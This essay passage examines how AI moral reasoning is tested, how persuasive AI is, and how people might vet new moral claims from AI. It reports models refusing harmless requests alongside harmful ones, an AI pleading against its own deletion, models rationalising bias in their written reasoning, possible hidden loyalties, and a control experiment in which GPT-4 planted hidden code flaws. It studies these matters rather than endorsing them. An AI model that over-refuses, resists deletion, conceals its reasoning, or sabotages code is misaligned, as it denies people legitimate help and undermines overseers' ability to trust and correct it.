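A high rating also doesn't show how a system reached its answer. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities set out a roadmap for testing this. According to the university news site UAB Reporter (2026), they distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them based on morally relevant considerations. A model that condemned slavery only by repeating its training texts would still give an appropriate answer.

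*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what the roadmap calls the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Language models have been trained on the standard moral test questions and commentary on them, so Haas and colleagues want testers to write questions the models were not trained on. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

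They also want testers to vary the details of each case. A competent model should judge lying to one's wife more acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. It should also give the same answer however the tester words the question. In one experiment they cite, models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

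Another difficulty is that moral views vary between cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that one model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks, with no stable view of its own. Haas and colleagues suggest that an international effort may be needed to write tests for different cultures. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap, does not believe today's AI systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

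### Familiar cases and new ones

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested some of these abilities separately. They asked six language models to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information they would need. Ordinary people did the same, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each case. About 590 other people then compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a model.

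The first experiment used twelve cases from published research. For the second, the researchers prepared twelve new ones with the moral language removed and the important features placed among irrelevant details. They analysed the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a skill score *β*. If ordinary people's score is 0, a system's answer beats theirs with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*β*)).

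The table converts the published scores for the first task, which was to identify the relevant features, into these probabilities. A figure above 50 means the raters preferred the model's answers to the human ones.

| Model | Wins on published cases (%) | Wins on new cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56 | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 41 |
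| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45 |

Four of the six models did better than people on published cases and none did worse, but on new cases none did better and three did worse. The models still explained the features they had noticed, and drew conclusions from them, about as well as people did. Kilov and colleagues infer that the usual tests overrate the models, because the writer of a tidy moral vignette has already picked out the features that matter.

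The result is suggestive at best, because each set has only twelve cases. The measure also still depends on the opinions of lay raters, who liked professional philosophers' answers to the new cases no better than those of ordinary people. Either philosophers are no better at judging such cases, or the raters could not recognize how their answers were better. If the raters missed this, they might also have missed strengths and weaknesses in the models' answers.

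A larger test gave a more favourable result. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) examined eight models and found that irrelevant material changed how many moral features they listed much more than it changed what those features were. The philosopher Seth Lazar explains the method in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* His team generated more than 4,000 cases, kept 1,000, and compared the features each model listed for the plain version of a case with those it listed after the team added distractions such as a surrounding chat transcript. He concludes that the distractions don't stop the models from identifying the morally relevant features, but acknowledges that the test may be too easy.

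The test also compares a model's answer only with the same model's answer to the plain case, so a model that overlooks something in both versions still does well. This limitation matters more for new moral claims. In 1750, a system that never listed a slave's own wishes among the relevant features could have passed.

Another test, MoReBench, does have an outside standard, because philosophers wrote detailed scoring criteria for its 1,000 moral cases. The best models met about 60 to 70 per cent of these criteria. Lazar's team then had models write the criteria, and scores rose as high as 89 per cent. He attributes the gain to clearer writing, since the human criteria were often ambiguous and scores also improved after his team tightened them. That explanation is reasonable, but scores could also have risen because the models' criteria left out considerations that models tend to miss.

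### Whether a model's judgments fit together

A model that argues from consistency should have consistent judgments. Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Lazar tested whether models do. They took statements that get better or worse as some feature increases, and wrote seven versions of each. For example, one statement might be that a charity saves some number of lives, from one to a million. A model then chooses repeatedly between each version and an unrelated statement, such as that a forest survives. If its preferences are coherent, it should choose the charity at least as often when the charity saves more lives.

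The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent. A base model, one not yet trained to act as an assistant, scored 10 per cent. Models were more coherent on subjects close to those covered in their moral training. Lazar suspects that this training gives a model a settled character only on familiar subjects, though his team has not yet tested the idea. If he is right, a model's moral judgment would be least dependable on questions that few people have thought about, which are also the questions on which people would most want new insights.

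### What counts as a right answer

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Of these, 52 compare the models' verdicts with a reference answer, which may come from paid members of the public or from experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single answer to match. Scoring against a reference answer also penalises a model for being right too early, as the answer sheet in a moral backtest does.

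Only ten of the papers assess whether a verdict is reasonable. Lazar prefers this standard, and says a reasonable response must be well argued and fall within a socially acceptable range. This suits an assistant that advises people with many different convictions. But when a claim is radical, the standard has much the same effect as scoring against a reference answer. For most of history, a demand to free every slave at once would have fallen outside the acceptable range, however well argued.

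Most of the models in these experiments are also old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Kilov and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer systems are much more capable in general, but their moral judgment may not have improved as much. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, discuss the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. They report evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they credit this largely to deliberate safety training. A moral realist may reply that a more intelligent system should be better at discovering moral truths, but agreement with present intuitions would not show that it had discovered any.

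### Persuasion

An AI system that made a new moral claim could also argue for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

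The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, and how much further the AI systems moved it in the same experiment. The coached debaters took part in a second experiment.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's additional effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
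| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

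The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more and faster. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In the last experiment, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations for Save the Children.

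In the opinion experiments, the AI argued for proposals that the debaters had picked because they expected to defend them well, so its success is no evidence that the proposals were right. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which chatbots talked people into them. So if many people accepted an AI's moral claim after discussing it with the AI, their agreement would be weak evidence for the claim.

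### Rules a model should question

Developers have to decide how a model should act when its moral reasoning conflicts with a rule or with common opinion. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written statement of principles called a constitution, and OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its Model Spec. Lazar thinks that Anthropic relies more on open-ended moral reasoning, and that OpenAI's approach is more legalistic and deliberately makes its models defer to authority. This is one critic's reading, but OpenAI has helped to fund his research, so he has no obvious reason to be harsh on it.

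Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and Lazar tested models on requests they had written, in which users wanted help getting round a rule that was unjust, absurd or made without proper authority, and helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok usually helped with the harmless requests but also with many harmful ones. Claude and Google's Gemini told the two kinds apart better, though every model sometimes upheld a rule that the researchers thought it should have questioned.

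In the 1850s, American federal law forbade people to help slaves escape. A model that never helped anyone break rules would have refused to help hide a runaway. But a model that ignored rules it judged unjust would be dangerous whenever its judgment was as poor as the eugenicists'. A developer could reduce this risk by letting a model argue openly against an accepted practice but not act on that view. People could then examine the argument before anything depended on it, although Hackenburg's results suggest that they might not examine it very well.

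Lazar sees two possibilities for much more powerful systems. Developers could build what he calls a "loving machine god", a system based on a demanding conception of moral truth. Or they could treat the system as liberals treat the state, limiting its power and requiring it to justify its actions in terms that the people subject to it could not reasonably reject. He prefers the second because he thinks the first should frighten anyone who does not share the chosen conception.

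The second option is safer while nobody can verify which conception is true, but its results depend on who counts as subject to the system. A system in 1750 might have left slavery unchallenged if it had owed a justification only to free citizens, but it could hardly have defended slavery to enslaved people if it had owed them one too.

### The search for a new claim

None of these studies reports a moral claim that an AI system made first and ethicists then took seriously. They were not designed to find one, since most give a model a case someone else wrote and score its response.

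Some earlier systems could not have produced a moral claim that went beyond their trainers' views. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics. A professional ethicist trained it by judging sample cases and rating how strongly four duties, such as respect for a patient's autonomy, applied to each possible response. The program was meant to predict what that ethicist would advise in new cases. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, and at its best it would only have repeated its trainer's opinion.

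Language models learn from many writers and can combine their ideas, so they are less limited in this way. But a model can give a sensible answer to a new case without making a new moral claim. It could settle the puzzle about the father and half-brother using only familiar ideas about families and harm. A new claim would be more like condemning a practice that almost everyone accepts, for a reason nobody had given before.

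Such a claim would be hard to document. Someone would have to check the whole conversation to make sure the user had not suggested the idea, then search for earlier statements of it. A current model learns from far more text than anyone could read, so an idea that seems original may come from an obscure writer. If a model had restated Gregory's argument in 1700, most readers would have thought it was new. The search would be easier with a vintage model, because there would be fewer texts to check.

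## Putting the marks of vindication to a new claim from an AI

People who hear a new moral claim from an AI cannot wait a century to see whether later generations endorse it, so they need to know which of the seven marks they could check early. The table compares the marks across five moral changes. It uses today's evidence for the four that most people now admire, and for eugenics it shows both how things looked around 1912 and what people found out later.

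| Mark | Abolition | End of footbinding | Women's equality | Wider moral circle | Eugenics | When people can check a new claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected facts | In part | Yes | Yes, on health and study | Growing, for animals | Apparently yes, later no | Before acceptance |
| Tested forecasts | Mixed | In part | Yes, on child deaths | Few | None, later failed | During a limited trial |
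| Consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but disputed for animals | Apparently yes, weak on inspection | Before acceptance |
| Testimony of the affected | Yes | Mixed | Divided | Indirect for animals | Absent, later hostile | Partly before, better during a trial |
| One-way change | Largely | Yes | Largely | Mixed | Apparently yes, later no | First signs during a trial, mostly afterwards |
| Independent convergence | Weak | Some | Unclear | Weak | Apparently strong, later weak | Before acceptance, if the sources are separate |
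| Resistance to rival explanation | Strong on profit, weaker on politics | Weak in the villages | Mixed | Mixed | Weak | Partly before, mostly afterwards |

Corrected facts and consistency are the easiest marks to check in advance, but eugenics seemed to have both in 1912. Testimony and resistance to rival explanations better distinguished abolition from eugenics, but people can only partly check those marks before they act. A new claim could therefore pass every early check and still be wrong.

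### Two stand-in claims

There is no well-documented case of a new moral claim from an AI, so two existing claims have to stand in for one. People have argued for both, and neither came from an AI:

- *The insect claim:* farming insects on a large scale is a grave wrong. This extends a concern that many people already have for other animals.
- *The parents claim:* parents do wrong by giving their own children advantages that other children lack. This contradicts something nearly everyone believes.

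Many defenders of insect farming rely on the belief that insects feel little or nothing. If tests that the industry already accepts for fish or crabs showed that farmed insects suffer, the insect claim would have the mark of corrected facts before anyone acted on it. The belief that parents may favour their own children depends much less on facts. A defender might say that private tutoring does other children no harm, which is false where children compete for a fixed number of university places. But a mother who accepted this correction could still think she owed more to her own child.

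In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman observed that opponents of women's rights always combined their moral claims with false factual ones. An AI could be very useful for finding such factual claims, because people can check the claims without trusting the AI's moral judgment. The newsletter essay *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026) predicts that facts will eventually settle almost all moral disagreements. One of its examples is how much weight to give different beings' experiences, which probably depends on solving the problem of consciousness.

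The essay also lists moral beliefs that no fact seems able to support or refute, such as the belief that all beings' experiences matter equally. It notes that in the 1700s this principle would have condemned slavery and the subordination of women. The principle also supports both stand-in claims, if insects have experiences. Most people who admire what it implies about slavery and women would reject what it implies about parents, so its success with past reforms does not settle how far to follow it now.

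A trial ban on insect farms could show whether fish farmers can find other feed at a reasonable price. As with the free-labour forecast, the result would show what the reform costs but wouldn't settle the moral question. Forecasts matter more to the claim that parents should not favour their own children, because some opponents expect parents to stop making much effort for any child if they are not allowed to favour their own. Volunteer parents in a school district could test this by pooling the money they spend on tutors.

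Consistency gives the insect claim good support. Someone who objects to boiling lobsters alive needs a reason to ignore insects, and small size is not a convincing one. She could instead stop caring about lobsters, but Philosophical Multicore says people who reflected would be unlikely to resolve such conflicts by giving up their concern for animals. People's convictions conflict on the claim about parents. Most people condemn an official who gives his son a public job, yet approve of a father who pays for his son's tutor. They can explain the difference by the official's duty to the public, and they also believe that a father who felt no special duty to his son would be a bad father.

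The insects cannot testify, although researchers can let them choose between conditions. Children without advantages can speak for themselves, but their parents might want to give them the same advantages if they could afford to, so the testimony would probably be divided. Too few people have accepted either claim to show whether those who do later change their minds.

Both claims have some independent support, though it is weak. Jains avoided harming insects long before modern animal advocates wrote about insects, but partly for the sake of their own rebirth. Plato wanted the rulers of his ideal city to raise their children in common, but his aim was to keep the rulers united.

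The parents claim may do better on the last mark, resistance to rival explanation. Hardly anyone owns an insect farm, so most people lose nothing by condemning such farms. A rich parent who accepted the parents claim, however, would be acting against her own interest and affections. Self-interest could not easily explain her change of mind, though it could explain a poor parent's.

### Claims that resemble past progress

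The insect claim scores better than the parents claim, at least on the marks people can check early, partly because the marks come from successful reforms. In those reforms, people had usually justified their treatment of some group with false beliefs, and both sides professed a common principle. A new claim of the same kind can show the same marks, but someone arguing that a widely shared principle is itself wrong has little to appeal to. If the parents claim were true, the marks might give almost no sign of it.

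A missing mark is strong evidence against a claim only if correct claims of that kind usually have it. Suppose, with invented figures, that among claims that extend present concern, 80 per cent of correct ones and 40 per cent of incorrect ones have the mark of consistency. The mark is then missing from 20 per cent of the correct claims and 60 per cent of the incorrect ones, so its absence would divide the odds that such a claim is correct by three. Now suppose that among claims against common conviction, 20 per cent of correct ones and 10 per cent of incorrect ones have the mark. Its absence would then multiply the odds by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, which hardly changes them. The parents claim's low score is therefore a poor reason to reject it, though it is no reason to accept it.

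Claims that fit the pattern well carry the opposite risk. A language model trained on many accounts of abolition and women's suffrage could present almost any proposal as the next step in the same line of moral progress. Eugenicists also thought of themselves as pioneers breaking with tradition. A claim's resemblance to past progress should count for nothing apart from the particular facts and arguments behind it.

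### How an AI can spoil the marks

AI systems have already changed people's political opinions more than elite debaters could. If a system persuaded nearly everyone of the insect claim, their agreement would be one source repeated many times. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) tested a related effect by adapting the psychologist Solomon Asch's method, in which people hear others give wrong answers before giving their own. In the study, 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that went against generally accepted norms. An AI that explained its answers influenced them about as much as a human majority did.

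Observers may also be unable to tell how many people independently support a claim. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants judged whether a person or a language model had written the justification for a choice. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. A hundred essays against insect farming might therefore look like the opinions of a hundred people even if one model wrote most of them.

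Agreement between AI models has a similar weakness. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs and trusting them where they agree, because systems that track the truth should reach the same answers. But models that learned from the same books and websites would also repeat the same mistakes, as the experts who relied on Goddard's family trees did. Agreement between AI and humans has the same problem. *Against Coercion* (2026) says there is "a decent chance" that the two will agree on moral values if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, but leaves open how either would discover them. They would also be likely to agree if the AI had simply learned from human texts.

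Convergence would be better evidence if the models came from separate traditions and rival developers. Shulman suggests that political factions should have people they trust involved in building or auditing AI systems. If a model that conservatives trusted produced a claim they disliked, and a model that progressives trusted produced the same claim, the models' bias toward their own users would not explain the match. But both models could still have learned the claim from the same texts, so testers would need to compare their training data.

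A model's training is also a rival explanation for whatever it says. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that what people now call AI ethics is the ethics of the designers. Lu would credit an AI with its own ethical standpoint only if it could derive moral principles itself, aim to act on them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. Lu compares Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using human-written rules and enormous amounts of calculation, with AlphaGo, which found new moves in the board game Go that professional players studied and adopted. Lu thinks people would similarly have reason to credit an AI with its own ethics if it developed new principles and people learned from them.

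The comparison with Go is limited because every game of Go ends with a winner. Professionals knew that AlphaGo's strange moves were good because it won with them. If people adopted a strange moral principle from an AI, they would have no such result to show whether they had learned something or had only been persuaded.

An AI might also make moral claims about itself, for example that it is wrong to delete it. Developers can train a system to say that it has interests or to deny it, so neither statement counts for much as testimony of the affected. Escapes by enslaved people were convincing because their owners had tried hard to prevent them. An AI's plea would be somewhat better evidence if its developers had tried to train the AI not to make it and had excluded texts about machine minds from the training data. Shulman raises a related doubt about advice that benefits an AI's developer,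 such as ChatGPT recommending regulation that favours the company that made it. He adds that outsiders cannot yet reliably rule out hidden loyalties in a model that someone else supplied.

### AI as a source of hypotheses

The philosopher David Enoch has proposed treating AI as a source of moral hypotheses that humans then judge. The idea is attractive because a suggestion can be worth examining wherever it came from. If an AI claims that a town's residents can't justify having different rules for stray dogs and rats, they can check this themselves, so the AI's training and any motives it may have matter much less.

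But the proposal depends on human judges, and their record is poor. Gregory's congregation heard a good argument against slavery and did nothing, while many educated people in 1912 judged eugenics sound. If an AI had made these claims, panels like these would have rejected the one against slavery and accepted the one for eugenics. Judges today know more about the mistakes of the past, but that may not protect them, since people in 1912 knew about slavery and many still accepted eugenics.

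A system could also generate more claims in a day than people could assess in a year. Even careful judges would then let some bad ones through, especially if the same system wrote the supporting arguments. They could reduce this risk by having people who had not talked to the AI restate each claim and look for the best arguments on both sides. That would be slow, but it would keep the system's persuasiveness from swaying the judges.

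### The ladder of evaluators

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a way to get beyond the limits of human judges. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers would therefore grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions, and developers would use the grades to train systems somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those systems would grade the next generation in the same way, and so on.

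The author admits that the ladder might fail. An ideal follower of Kant might reason as well as an ideal utilitarian, so more competent reasoners might still reach different conclusions. At some level, the graders might also no longer recognise reasoning better than their own. The author still puts the odds at about 60 per cent that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

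*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, by Carlsmith, proposes a similar sequence, in which the best human judges do the grading at first and AI later helps with the supervision. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. He thinks ethics may be a hard case because it never provides the kind of feedback available to someone who makes long-range forecasts about technology, who can practise on shorter ones and see how they turn out. Even if philosophers come to agree, that does not show they are right. He adds that there may be no objectively correct way to extend human moral concepts to new cases, such as medical experiments on pigs. If so, this sequence could at best teach AIs to reason in ways humans would endorse on reflection.

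Mistakes at the bottom of the ladder could also survive to the top. Suppose philosophers in 1750 had graded the first systems. They could have graded competence honestly and still marked down an argument for freeing every slave at once, because it ignored considerations they thought any sensible person would weigh. The systems that did well would then have passed this standard on to later ones.

A small risk at each step adds up. If each generation of graders had a 95 per cent chance of picking a successor that reasons better, rather than one that only sounds better, the chance that ten generations would all pick correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Later graders might notice and repair an earlier mistake, which would improve these odds, but they might also have learned to approve of it.

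*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) gives reasons to take that risk seriously. Good moral reasoning can be hard to tell from rhetoric that justifies a conclusion, and a model's written reasoning can rationalise a bias without mentioning it. Some researchers have proposed letting two AIs debate while a judge decides which is right. But researchers need questions with known answers to test whether such debates lead judges to the truth, and there is no known answer for a new moral claim.

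### Trusting the methods that work elsewhere

Because moral questions lack known answers, Shulman proposes testing methods of reasoning on other subjects. Developers can already train an AI to follow rules written in ordinary language, so they could write different sets of rules for reasoning and measure how well an AI does under each on questions with known answers. One rule might be to write down a hypothesis before looking at the data, and another to ask whether one would judge a case the same way if the political sides were reversed. Developers would then have the AI apply the rules that did best to questions whose answers nobody can check.

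Shulman cites evidence from science that rules can make a large difference. He says that only about half of the studies in leading journals may hold up when others repeat them. But studies published as Registered Reports, which a journal accepts based on their plans before anyone knows the results, have held up about as well as they should.

He adds that the set of rules should be small and simple, so that nobody can hide the desired answers in it. He also says developers should train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and keep improving the rules until the AI fails. Researchers at Redwood Research tried something similar by having GPT-4 write computer code with hidden flaws and testing ways to catch them. They made some progress but did not catch every flaw.

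Of the three proposals, this one depends least on anyone's moral opinions. Its main weakness is that good methods for science might not be good methods for ethics. Bentham's Bulldog calls it arguably the most promising plan, but concedes that an AI might also need to start from the right moral intuitions, and that if it starts from wrong ones, reasoning well might only make its beliefs more consistent with them.

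R. A. Fisher's career illustrates the difficulty. Few people have contributed more to the methods of checkable science, and anyone choosing advisers by that standard in 1924 would have chosen him. Yet he supported sterilisation. A defender of Shulman's plan could reply that it selects methods, not people, and that Penrose used Fisher's methods to argue against eugenics. But those methods corrected the claims about heredity, not the belief that the state may sterilise people for the good of others.

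The plan would therefore help most with the factual parts of a moral claim. An AI that had proved reliable about animal behaviour could be a good guide to whether insects feel pain. Its record would be a weaker reason to trust its claims about what parents owe their children.

Shulman would also check the chosen rules on hard historical questions, such as whether an AI with only the data available in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. He warns that such questions are not independent, because an AI trained on the answer about quantum mechanics has also learned something about nuclear weapons. The reforms in a moral backtest are not independent of each other either.

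### Argument and authority

Someone can accept an AI's moral claim because she has followed the argument for it, in which case she could defend the claim even if the AI had never existed. But if her reason is trust in the AI, evidence that the AI is unreliable would remove that reason. People properly accept many facts on authority, such as a doctor's diagnosis, but they can usually find out how often doctors are right.

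In practice, people may not know which of these they are doing. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 663 people in Britain everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger for $300. An AI recommended the selfish choice, giving some participants good reasons, some no reasons, and some absurd ones, including a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels. The recommendation with no reasons moved people about 7 points toward selfishness on the study's scale, and good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way.

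Participants who saw good reasons nevertheless reported rethinking their answers more than those who saw none. This is a problem for the mark of one-way change, which depends partly on converts explaining what was wrong with their old view. Some converts may cite reasons that had little to do with their conversion. In another of these experiments, the researchers found no sign that an AI's earlier bad advice made people less willing to follow it. Shulman's plan would give people an AI with a good record, but they may largely ignore that record.

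Little was at stake in these dilemmas, and people might think harder about a demand to change how they raise their children. But the result suggests a practical test. A group could try to reconstruct the argument a few weeks later, without the AI, and present it to people who don't know where it came from. If the claim then loses most of its appeal, its supporters had probably deferred to the AI.

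*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that in fields where AI can outperform experts, its output should count as one reason among others and should not replace a person's own judgment. An AI's endorsement of a new moral claim should usually count as a weak reason to believe it, and is a better reason to investigate it. When few candidate claims are true, most of those that a fairly accurate system endorses could still be false, as the arithmetic of the moral backtest showed.

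A harder case would arise if an AI had an argument too complicated for any human to follow. People could then accept its conclusion only on authority. Enoch's proposal would rule out accepting it on authority, because no human could judge the hypothesis. The ladder and Shulman's plan would allow it, but no one has yet shown that either works for ethics. Until someone does, people could ask the system for simpler arguments, or for consequences of the claim that they can test, and otherwise treat the conclusion as unproven.

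### Whether the demand is too strict

One objection is that these standards would have blocked abolition. The four settlers who protested in Germantown in 1688 had a strong argument from consistency, and they could have pointed to slaves who ran away. But they had no tested forecasts, few converts and no sign of independent convergence. A committee that required all seven marks would have turned them down, much as the Quaker meetings in effect did.

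The objection defeats any rule that people should ignore a claim until it has all the marks. But the settlers first wanted their fellow Quakers to stop buying and owning people, and they did not need all the marks for that. A half-convinced Quaker could free the people he held with little risk to anyone else. The Quakers eventually acted in stages, first against members who traded in slaves and later against those who owned them, long before Parliament acted.

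Eugenicists, by contrast, asked for the power to do permanent harm to people who had not agreed to it. A claim that would authorise force needs much more support than one that asks its supporters to stop using force. A slaveholder would be partly right to object that abolition also used force, against him and his property, and that this rule is itself a liberal one. But he might accept another reason for the rule, which is that some mistakes cannot be undone. A government can compensate an owner if a reform proves mistaken, but Virginia could not reverse Carrie Buck's sterilisation.

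### Delay, error and reversible trials

Waiting for more evidence can do enormous harm. After the Germantown protest, 145 years passed before Parliament voted to free the slaves in its colonies. Acting too soon can also do great harm, as Virginia's sterilisation law did. Let *p* be the probability that a moral claim is right, *D* the harm of delay if it is right, and *E* the harm of acting if it is wrong. Acting now does less expected harm than waiting if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*E*, which means that

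*p* > *E* / (*D* + *E*).

If acting on a mistaken claim would do nine times as much harm as delaying action on a correct one, people should be more than 90 per cent sure that the claim is right before they act. If they can make the change easy to undo, so that a mistake would do only a quarter as much harm as delay, being just over 20 per cent sure is enough.
Running a smaller trial does not in itself lower the threshold, because a trial that covers a tenth of the cases reduces both the harm it could do and the harm it could prevent to a tenth. But a small trial limits the damage from a mistake and produces evidence for the next decision.

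The formula can mislead when *D* is very large. Farms could hold so many insects that, if insects matter, almost any delay would be terrible, and even a tiny *p* would seem to justify drastic action. Eugenicists also claimed that the future of whole nations was at stake. Such claims can justify urgent research and cheap precautions, but high stakes alone are not enough to justify irreversible measures, because anyone could then justify them by describing a large enough disaster.

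People can handle this by requiring more evidence as a change becomes harder to undo.

| Stage | What people do | What they should have first |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Publish the claim and say that an AI made it | A clear statement of the argument |
| Voluntary practice | Supporters live by the claim themselves | An argument they can follow without the AI |
| Limited trial | One region or institution changes its rules until a set date | Checked facts, testimony from those who can give it, and written forecasts from both sides |
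| Lasting law | The change applies to everyone | Good trial results, few people going back, and no better rival explanation |

Women's suffrage in the United States went through something like the last two stages, though nobody planned it that way. States adopted it at different times, so Miller could later measure its effect on child deaths. Legislators could have watched for such effects as more states adopted it if they had collected the right figures.

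A limited trial may be irreversible for the people in it. Virginia first tested its sterilization law on a single patient, and her operation was permanent. The people judging a trial should also do so without help from the AI that proposed the change, because it could persuade them that a failed trial had succeeded.

To try out the insect claim, a government could stop licensing new insect farms for five years, fund research on insect pain, and let the ban lapse unless lawmakers renewed it. If the claim were wrong, some investors would lose money and fish feed might cost more for a while. The parents claim is harder to try out safely, because children can't repeat the years a mistake affects. A university could admit some of its students by lottery from among qualified applicants, which would reduce the advantage of paid tutoring. But if the claim were wrong, an applicant who lost her place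 because of the lottery could not get that year back, so the university would owe her at least a second chance to apply.
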